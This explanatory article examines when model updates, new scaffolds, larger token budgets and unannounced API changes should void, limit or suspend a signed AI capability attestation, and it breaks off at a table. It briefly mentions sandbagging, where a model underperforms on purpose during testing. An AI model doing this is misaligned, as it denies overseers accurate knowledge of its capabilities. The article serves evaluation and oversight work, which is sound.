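# When changes after testing should void or limit an AI capability attestation

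## What does a capability attestation claim, and how can it become out of date?

An AI capability attestation is a named evaluator's signed statement about the result of a capability test, made for readers who may not see the test. Such statements matter most for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, because the test questions are often too hazardous to publish. Policymakers, customers, investors and insurers may then have little evidence beyond the evaluator's signed statement. But the evaluator tested one version of the model, under one set of conditions, on certain days. Afterwards the developer may train the model further, users may connect it to new tools, and researchers may find better ways to get results from it. Whether the attestation still holds depends on which of these changes happened and exactly what the evaluator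 claimed.

### What evaluators test, and who signs

A dangerous capability test scores a model on questions or tasks that stand in for steps towards serious harm. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It runs automated question sets, which another model grades, and sets multi-step agent tasks, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. Experts also probe the model by hand, and some studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

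A score means little without a threshold, the level of capability at which a framework, law or evaluator calls for more protection. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and whether they fixed those scores before running the test.

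A test always measures a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) together with the conditions they run under. The evaluator chooses the settings and tools, turns safeguards on or off, and usually runs the model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it plan, take notes and act over many steps. The evaluator also sets a budget of tokens, time, money and attempts. The weights and these conditions together are the tested configuration.

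Government institutes and a small number of outside organisations sign these attestations. The outside organisations include METR, which tests how well models act on their own, and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities. One person in the industry, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. McCaslin and colleagues propose that when the details of a test would help someone make a weapon, the developer should give them to an independent body and publish that body's statement in the model report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that whole audits have a public summary, with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair.

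A developer's report on its own tests differs from a capability attestation, even when a standard evaluation service produces the report. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance tools for models in use, notes that trust in such a report depends on the developer being honest and complete, and that none of the three vendors it examined cryptographically signs evaluation results. A test result signed by an outside party is still not a guarantee. The AI Security Institute calls independent evaluations a "snapshot" and considers the science too young to certify that a system is safe.

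### Why the reader cannot tell when an attestation has gone stale

The reader of an attestation does not have the test, and so cannot run it again after each change or judge whether a new tool is relevant to the questions. Evaluators have good reasons to keep tests secret, because developers could train on a test they had seen, and in biology the questions and answer keys may themselves be hazardous.

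The effort behind a score is also hard to see. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, while independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to the voluntary disclosure standard it follows. A reader who knows this will treat a low score with more caution, but few reports include such details. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). Information about the evaluator's access and resources averaged 0.35. They also want every report to include "obsolescence criteria", such as substantial fine-tuning or a change in system components, so that readers can tell when the findings are out of date.

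The model itself can also change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models through an API, an interface for other people's software. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but none published enough for an outsider to check that the model now answering requests is the one in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model. Developers can also change the system prompt, the safety classifiers, the tools or the amount of computing each answer gets without changing the weights. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The study relied on public documents and ordinary API access, so it measures what outsiders can verify, not how often developers make such changes.

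The reader of an attestation depends on whoever can see the changes made after testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

### Three claims under one signature

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests model M on an undisclosed test with a threshold of 60%. M scores 40%, which leaves a margin of 20 points between the result and the threshold. The evaluator signs a statement with the score and the conclusion that M is below the threshold. A reader can take three claims from this statement, and they become out of date in very different ways.

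One claim is a record of a past measurement, that M scored 40% on those days and in that configuration. Later changes to M can't make this false. Only a mistake or a lie in the original work could, such as a faulty answer key. The record also establishes less than it appears to. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present a score as a direct measurement of capability when it is an inference based on a theory of what being capable at the task means. On a philosophical account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The record shows how M performed, but not how hard it tried or how well the testers helped it.

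Another is a finding that M can solve the problems that earned it the 40%. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat success on a task as conclusive evidence that the system can do at least that much. Changes that make M more capable, such as new tools or better prompting, therefore give a reader no reason to drop the finding. It can still lapse if the developer trains the skill away or adds a safeguard that blocks it. Success on a test also does not show how far the skill carries over to real work.

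The ceiling claim, that M cannot reach 60%, is the fragile one. Added capability can make it false, and it was the hardest of the three to establish. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds at all, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers' elicitation (their effort to draw out a model's best performance) has succeeded fully. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model may let it succeed at tasks it failed before. Researchers who put great effort into elicitation tend to be modest about their results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated attempts, and still calls its scores a conservative lower bound.

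That argument is right about ceilings on everything anyone could ever do with a model, but it is weaker against narrower claims. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a poor score on a very easy test can be strong evidence that a capability is missing. Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, though they think current evaluations fall short of this. So an evaluator can defend a ceiling claim, with varying strength, if the claim is limited to a described set of ways of running the model.

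### The ceiling claim as a formula

Written out, the claim is:

max S(w, e) < T, taken over all e in E

In words, the highest score that these weights reach, over all the ways of running them that the attestation covers, is below the threshold. The symbols stand for the following:

- w is the weights, meaning one particular checkpoint (a saved state of the model during or after training).
- e is one way of running those weights: a choice of settings, prompts, tools, scaffold, safeguards and running budget. Where outsiders can fine-tune the model, it includes what they do to the weights first.
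- E is the set of all the ways that the attestation covers.
- S(w, e) is the score that weights w get on the test when someone runs them in way e.
- T is the threshold, on the same scale as the score.

The evaluator has to define what counts as "the score". In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run. Whether it passes a 60% threshold depends on which number the evaluator uses.

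The set E is harder to define. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says testers should look for the score that is likely within reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would apply. It concedes that there will always be further ways to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Whoever writes the attestation therefore has to decide what E includes, and readers need to know that decision to understand what the ceiling covers.

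The evaluator never observes the maximum in the formula. He tries a handful of ways and reports the best score he found, which for M is 40%. Call the distance between that score and the true maximum the gap, g. The ceiling claim is then true exactly when

40 + g < 60, that is, when g < 20.

So the margin is the amount by which testing can underestimate the model before the claim fails. McCaslin and colleagues use an invented table to show how a gap can arise with no change to the weights. Their model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when the testers also extend the resource limits and take the best of five answers. An evaluator who tested only under standard conditions would have reported a margin of 12.7 points below a 60% threshold, but the gap would have been at least 16.4 points. Part of that gap comes from taking the best of five answers,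 which is another reason to state how the score was computed.

### Four ways for the claim to fail

The developer can replace the weights, w. More post-training (all training after the initial large-scale run) produces new weights, which the formula does not cover. The old claim may still be true of the old checkpoint, but that is little use to a reader if the developer serves the new one under the same name.

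The set of ways to use a model can grow. The AI Security Institute lists such changes that should prompt new tests: web search or other software linked to the model, longer context windows, a fine-tuning interface, and new third-party agent frameworks. Releasing open weights, which anyone can download and modify, enlarges the set more than any of these. The effect on an attestation depends on its wording. If the evaluator of M covered "any publicly available scaffold", a new public scaffold falls inside E, and it makes the claim false if it lifts M to 60%. If the evaluator covered only the scaffolds on a list, the claim stays true but no longer describes what people are doing with M.

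The estimate of the highest score can turn out to have been too low, without any change to the model or its surroundings. Suppose someone finds that M, with its original weights and with means that E already covered, scores 65%. The ceiling claim was then already false on the day it was signed. The testers may have lacked time or skill, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In practice it can be hard to tell whether the estimate was too low or the set of means has grown, because a prompting trick discovered in March was also available in January.

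Finally, T can change. A threshold is a judgement about risk, often based on how well people do on the same test or on what a panel of experts finds alarming. If a new panel decides that a score of 45% is already worrying and lowers T to match, M's margin shrinks from 20 points to 5, even though M has not changed. If the panel lowers T to 40%, the claim fails.

The sizes of these effects differ a good deal, and the evidence on them is of uneven quality.

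### Void, limited, suspended, superseded

Voiding an attestation after every change would be simple but expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months. Their audits are broader than a single capability test, but repeating work of that kind after every update would be impractical. Four statuses allow a more measured response. They apply only to the ceiling claim, because the record of the 40% stays true under all of them.

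| Status | What it means for the reader | Invented case for model M |
|---|---|---|
| Void | Stop relying on the claim | A tester reaches 65% with the original weights and means that E covered |
| Limited | Rely on the claim only for a narrower case | The developer adds web search, and the claim still holds for M without it |
| Suspended | Wait for a re-test | The developer trains M further and nobody yet knows the effect |
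| Superseded | Use the newer statement | The evaluator tests the new checkpoint and signs a new attestation |

An attestation may have been correct and still be superseded. If an attestation is void, it does not support its claim, even if the claim later proves true.

Published proposals cover most of what is needed to suspend or limit an attestation after a change. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to flag or downgrade a certification pending review when a material change occurs, which amounts to suspension. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the reasoning for limits. An update reopens only the links in the argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes, so evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about the unchanged parts. If the provider will not reveal what changed, the reader has only a narrower or conditional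 authorisation. The most detailed proposal is Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026), which ties each piece of evidence to a configuration and a list of dependencies, so that a change invalidates evidence in proportion to what it affects. He states that nobody has validated any part of the scheme empirically. These proposals all assume that someone knows which evidence depends on which parts of the system. A change in weights can have effects anywhere, so suspension is usually the right status until someone reruns the test.

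### Dates and events

An attestation can lapse because of an event or because a set date has passed. An event, such as new weights or a new tool, breaks a particular premise of the claim, which shows what needs re-testing. But event-based expiry works only if someone notices the event and tells the reader. An expiry date doesn't depend on anyone reporting a change, so it also covers changes that nobody announced or that happened outside the developer's control, such as a slow improvement in public scaffolds.

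*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, recommends that every governance document state which events end its validity and how long it can go before someone must revalidate it, regardless of what has happened. The document should also name who has to start the revalidation. A time limit is clearly needed when the developer's everyday work is likely to make the claim false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this point about a structured argument that a model lacked the capabilities to deceive and work against its overseers. The developer will be actively working to introduce many of the capabilities that could undermine the argument, so its reviewers recommend asking how long it stays valid and what justifies that period.

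The two grounds also justify different statuses. If M's attestation expires on a fixed date, suspension is enough, because the expiry alone gives no new evidence about whether M can reach 60%. The claim is void if a tester has reached 65% by means that E covered, no matter how many months remain before the expiry date.

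## Does further training by the developer void the attestation?

Developers usually keep training a model past the checkpoint an evaluator tested. Further training should usually suspend a ceiling claim, though it does not by itself void the claim. It can add enough capability to use up a comfortable margin, and outsiders often cannot tell that it has happened.

### What developers change after a test

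Further reinforcement learning (RL) is the change most likely to raise a capability score. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Safety tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests, can lower its score on a dangerous capability test without removing the underlying knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the coding model refused every prompt in a set of long-form questions about biological threats, so those questions did not measure its knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 77%, just under the experts' consensus score of 80%. It would have scored above 80% if OpenAI had counted refusals as successes. The way an evaluator counts refusals can therefore determine whether a model scores above or below a threshold.

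Developers also make cheaper versions of their models. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Quantisation, the most common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. A compressed model is usually a little weaker than the original. Distillation can produce a weaker or a stronger model, since a developer may improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a newer and stronger one.

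Any of these changes can reach users under an unchanged name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is "continually iterating" on its models. The card's scores for previously launched models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. Training by customers, or by people who hold the weights, is a separate problem because the developer may not control it.

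### How much post-training can add

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, shows both models' scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rising during RL. The larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 with RL that cost $2.6 million, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7 with RL that cost $0.9 million. Gains of this size would cut the hypothetical model M's 20-point margin to about 6 or 3 points.

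These are the developer's own figures, and the RL was meant to improve coding. The figures also cover the whole RL run, while an update made after an attestation may be only the last part of a run. Dangerous skills that have little in common with the training tasks may improve much less. Hacking is close enough to coding that a similar gain would not be surprising.

RL gains are also fairly predictable while the developer keeps to one method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which drew on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, fits the pass rate to an S-shaped curve defined by its ceiling, its steepness, and the amount of computing at its midpoint. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched the final results. A developer could therefore tell the evaluator where on its curve the tested checkpoint sits, which would give readers a rough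 forecast of what more of the same training might add. At the midpoint, for example, half of the possible gain is still to come. The forecast would not hold for a new training method, because different methods levelled off at different ceilings.

An evaluator can get another hint by running the model many times on each task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models with higher scores on this measure before RL generally had higher scores afterwards too. When RL followed supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), it mostly "sharpened" the model, which learned to solve at the first attempt what it could already solve within 32 attempts. When the researchers applied RL directly to the pre-trained model, it also expanded the range of problems the model could solve. A ceiling claim that holds over many attempts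 therefore has some protection against later RL, but how much depends on the order of training. The experiments used school-level mathematics problems, which are very different from most dangerous capabilities.

A developer can produce a stronger model without new training. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes a way to combine the weights of checkpoints saved during an earlier RL run. On two of the training histories it examined, the combined models beat every checkpoint the researchers measured. The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters for mathematics and 7 billion for code, but the result is a good reason to write an attestation's trigger as "any change in the weights" rather than "any further training" or "training above a certain cost".

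### Which checkpoint did the evaluator test?

Testing before release often overlaps with the end of training, so the model can change while the evaluator is still testing it. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes one such case. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the 7 November checkpoint was to be considered final. The next day it was told that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and the evaluation results, and was advised to re-run the evaluations if possible. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

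METR collected the results in its report after the bug notice, except where the report clearly refers to an early checkpoint. Some of the supporting evidence comes from an early checkpoint, including three of the five attempts at each of two long software projects, which METR scored by hand. Eleven of the 31 AI research task transcripts in which METR read the model's reasoning also came from an early checkpoint. In its timeline, METR does not describe the bug or say whether the repair changed the weights.

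In its system card, OpenAI describes METR's work as done "on the locked checkpoint". That fits the main results, but the card doesn't mention the early checkpoint or the bug. METR's fuller account shows which evidence applies to the released model. An attestation could also include a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit is altered. Anyone with the weights could then check whether they are the ones the evaluator tested.

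A model's name was an even worse guide to its capabilities in the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

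Anthropic had already given the newer checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an "early" version from a much stronger "April" version, and reports that partners got access to the April version on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore described an older checkpoint than the one in use when AISI published them. Epoch AI found that the shared name had misled people, some of whom cited the early version's scores to argue that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

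### Why ten runs cannot separate 30% from 60%

Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to establish that a rise from three completions to six is a real improvement. If the newer training made no difference, the nine completions would fall at random among the twenty runs. There are 184,756 ways to divide twenty runs into two groups of ten, and in 68,332 of them the nine completions split at least as unevenly as three and six. The probability of such a split by chance is therefore about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

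If the first checkpoint completed 3 of 10 runs, the second would need to complete 9 of 10 to pass the cut-off (p = 0.02), because 8 of 10 would miss it (p = 0.07). To detect a true rise from 30% to 60% four times out of five, an evaluator would need about 50 runs of each checkpoint. That would be expensive at up to 100 million tokens a run, the limit AISI used on its ranges. Larger samples can reveal much smaller changes. When OpenAI compared simulated conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, the same test detected a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%, at a looser cut-off of 0.1.

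A result of p = 0.37 does not show that the two checkpoints are equally capable. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 12 points in favour of the older checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the newer one. Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is stronger. On Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while the early version was very close to GPT-5.5. The index includes AISI's ranges, so it is not fully independent of them. An evaluator could also compare the number of steps completed in each run, which carries more information than pass or fail.

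For a ceiling claim, however, a single success can matter more than a comparison of rates. Suppose an evaluator had signed a statement in April saying that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower". Three completions by the newer checkpoint would make that statement false of the model partners were using, whatever a significance test showed. They would not prove that the training produced the capability. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts and failed them all, its true completion rate could still have been as high as 26%, because a model with that rate fails ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

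### Updates that nobody announces

A well-known early study of change in a hosted model, from 2023, compared versions of ChatGPT that were publicly identified as different. Newer studies test for changes that occur while a model's name stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and requested one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. These endpoints also return log probabilities, which show how likely each of the leading candidates for that token was. The values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24. They flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12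 standard deviations above its usual level.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. One of the 37 was at xAI. They found none at OpenAI, but they watched 19 endpoints there for a combined 6.9 years, which is too little to rule out a rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. They also asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

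Monitoring a model's log probabilities can detect a single step of fine-tuning in laboratory tests, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the text of the reply. It searches for short inputs at which two tokens tie as the most likely reply. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them.

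With a two-way tie, three replies will match by chance a quarter of the time, so the researchers used up to five such inputs per endpoint and looked for shifts that lasted at least four days. They watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one of these, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. An attestation for the smaller model would have been worthless to anyone using that endpoint, even though the model name in their software had stayed the same.

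A provider can also replace the model for only some requests. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), no single reply reveals this, and false alarms are likely because honest providers differ in their settings and default instructions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests for providers secretly serving a heavily compressed version of the model. A dishonest provider might recognise an auditor's questions and answer those with the genuine model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

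None of these methods shows whether a model has become more dangerous. They react to new weights, but also to new hardware, new software and changed system prompts. An alarm justifies suspending a ceiling claim until the provider explains the alarm or the evaluator tests again, but it doesn't justify voiding the claim. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, since monitoring a public endpoint would miss a stronger checkpoint that the developer uses only internally.

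### Models that learn during use

The changes discussed so far were distinct events, even if hidden. A model that kept training while people used it would change continuously. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It gradually gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It also learns to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason. After six months, the evaluator's report no longer describes the model in use, although nobody decided to release a new version.

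The essay distinguishes further training from memory, which lets a model look up notes or documents without changing its weights. In an attestation, memory is part of e, the way the model is run, not w. Memory can still raise a score, since an assistant with six months of notes on a company's network may complete an attack that it would fail with an empty memory. An evaluator who tested with an empty memory should therefore limit the ceiling claim to that case or test with a full memory.

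The essay's proposed remedies include logs of what the model has learned and "drift bounds", which would require a new evaluation once a model had moved a set distance from its tested state. Neither exists in mature form. The distance would have to be measured in capability, which means regular re-testing, and a model that learns from every interaction could also learn from the tests. This is mostly a problem for the future, although memory is already in common use. According to the essay, as of January 2026 continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was still some way off.

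### Any change of weights, or only a material one?

A rule that any change of weights voids an attestation would have advantages. The evaluator tested one set of weights, a hash can show whether they have changed, and the developer could not argue that an important change was trivial. But if developers update their models as often as OpenAI suggests, the rule would void many attestations within weeks of signing. Readers would also lose useful information. If M missed a threshold by 20 points and its developer then compressed it to save money, readers would have little reason to think that it could now pass.

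The alternative is to act only on a material change, which company frameworks and laws define differently. This saves a lot of testing, but someone, usually the developer, has to decide what is material, often before anyone has measured the effect. Cost is a poor guide, since Xiaomi's cheaper RL run produced the larger gain. A quick comparison can also mislead. A developer who ran two checkpoints ten times each and got the results AISI obtained on "The Last Ones" could truthfully report "no statistically significant change".

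A better rule combines the two by suspending the claim after any change of weights until the developer or evaluator shows that the change is small compared with the margin. A short re-test may be enough to show this after compression, but usually not after more RL, unless the margin is very wide.

| Change since the test | Ceiling claim for the model now in use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More RL, or new weights made from saved checkpoints | Suspended | The gain may exceed the margin, and nobody has measured it |
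| The new checkpoint reaches the threshold | Void | The claim is false of the model people are using |
| Safety tuning only | Stands after a short re-test, if the original test got past refusals | Refusals can hide a capability, and tuning is unlikely to add one |
| Compression of the tested weights | Stands after a short re-test | The new version is probably no stronger |
| Distillation into another model | Limited to the original model | The evaluator never tested the other one |
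| Detected change of unknown kind | Suspended | It may be a software update or a different model |
| Learning from users | Limited to the tested snapshot | The weights keep moving away from it |

An updated model should always be compared with the checkpoint the evaluator tested, not with the version just before it. If each update to M adds 3 points, the developer can fairly call each one small, but after seven updates M has gained 21 points and passed the threshold.

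## How much can new tools, scaffolds and larger running budgets add to an unchanged model?

A model can score far higher without any change to its weights. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with one scaffold and 99.9% with another on the same day. Most changes have a smaller effect, and METR found one case in which the developer's own scaffold seemed to make a model do worse. An evaluator therefore has to judge each new tool, scaffold or budget by what the original test lacked.

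### One model, two scaffolds

Both Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize runs the benchmark and tested Astra on unpublished games. Its Standard harness, or scaffold, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation grows long, replaces earlier material with a summary (compaction).

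The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other. With the setting at "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The Provider Adapter runs cost less, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the gap between harnesses.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the cause for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output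 tokens. ARC Prize's result for Astra is better evidence because an outside party obtained it on hidden games, while OpenAI tested its own model on public ones.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the comparable one because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The press often ignored this. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%. OpenAI instead recommends comparing models with the settings its products use, because these best match real-world use.

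OpenAI's argument is more relevant to a ceiling claim, because the reader wants to know the highest score people can reach, and any customer of OpenAI's API can switch on both settings. If an evaluator had tested Astra only in the Standard harness and signed a statement that it could not reach 70% with any settings the developer offers, the statement would have been false when signed. The 36-point gap is specific to long games in which the model must remember what it has learned, and there is no reason to expect the same gain on, say, short biology questions.

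### How the software raises a score

A language model takes in and produces text, and a scaffold turns that text into actions through a loop. In ReAct, a very simple scaffold, the software sends the model a task and the model replies with an action, such as a command. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the conversation, and the model picks its next action. A model that makes a mistake can read the error message and try something else, which it cannot do in a single reply. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also describes Triframe, a more complicated scaffold in which a separate advisor works on strategy before every action.

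Tools let the model hand over work that it does badly or can't do at all. Web search supplies facts missing from its training, and code execution lets it calculate exactly and reuse programs. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a third-party harness with code execution, the model wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

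Repeated attempts help even if the model learns nothing from its failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. But someone has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, while a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no idea which one is right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested repeated submissions with and without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not.

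Several copies of a model can also divide up a task or work on the same problem separately. In the same study, using a fixed budget for ten short runs instead of one long one raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs (the study used just 12 FrontierMath problems). *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which tested agents on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, finds that the gains from one long session shrink until it is better to use the remaining tokens on new sessions. An evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the budget may therefore miss the model's best score.

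### When a new scaffold adds nothing

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own scaffold and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. With Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, the preliminary estimate was under an hour. METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. METR suspects that Codex suits a somewhat different way of working than METR's tasks require. METR later compared scaffolds on a newer set of tasks and found that neither Codex nor Anthropic's Claude Code beat its default scaffolds for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

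Compaction was part of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3, but when METR tried a simple scaffold that compacted the conversation automatically, it too appeared to do worse than METR's own scaffold. A new scaffold adds most when the old one was missing something important, which probably explains the different results. ARC Prize deliberately keeps its Standard harness bare, while METR had already refined its scaffold for long tasks.

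A weak scaffold can't make a ceiling claim false, because adding another way of running the model to E never lowers the maximum. METR's result is therefore reassuring about the two alternatives it tried, but it is little evidence about other scaffolds. For those, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently.

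Some scaffolds help mainly by making a model faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex at the default time limit, but a longer limit closed most of the gap. An evaluator who tested with a slow scaffold and plenty of time may therefore have already measured much of what a faster scaffold would add.

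### How hacking scores grow with the token budget

AISI's 2026 paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports hacking tests in which AISI and Irregular, a company with its own private tests, gave models much larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average attempt under the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60, so a misuser could easily afford a larger budget than an evaluator who stopped at a few million tokens had used.

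Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also changes the estimated time horizon, which AISI calculates at an 80% success rate for its narrower hacking tasks. For the best current models, it was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

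The gains continue beyond 50 million tokens. On its two simulated networks, AISI found improvements of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI still keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for one series of tests, because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. It accepts that results under this limit understate what the models can do. Like ARC Prize's Standard harness, that series is suitable for comparing models, but it is a poor basis for a claim about the most a model can do.

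METR, by contrast, saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt when it allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million, the largest budget METR had ever used. This was partly because the scaffold used more tokens per action with this model than with earlier ones. The tasks also differed, as METR's main tests were mostly software engineering and AI research tasks, while AISI's were hacking tasks in which the model learned whether it had succeeded. Even within cybersecurity, the gains depend on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that a larger budget raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive test.

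*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, whose lead author works at AISI, extended the comparison to other subjects. It measured how much models gained from budgets larger than those published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
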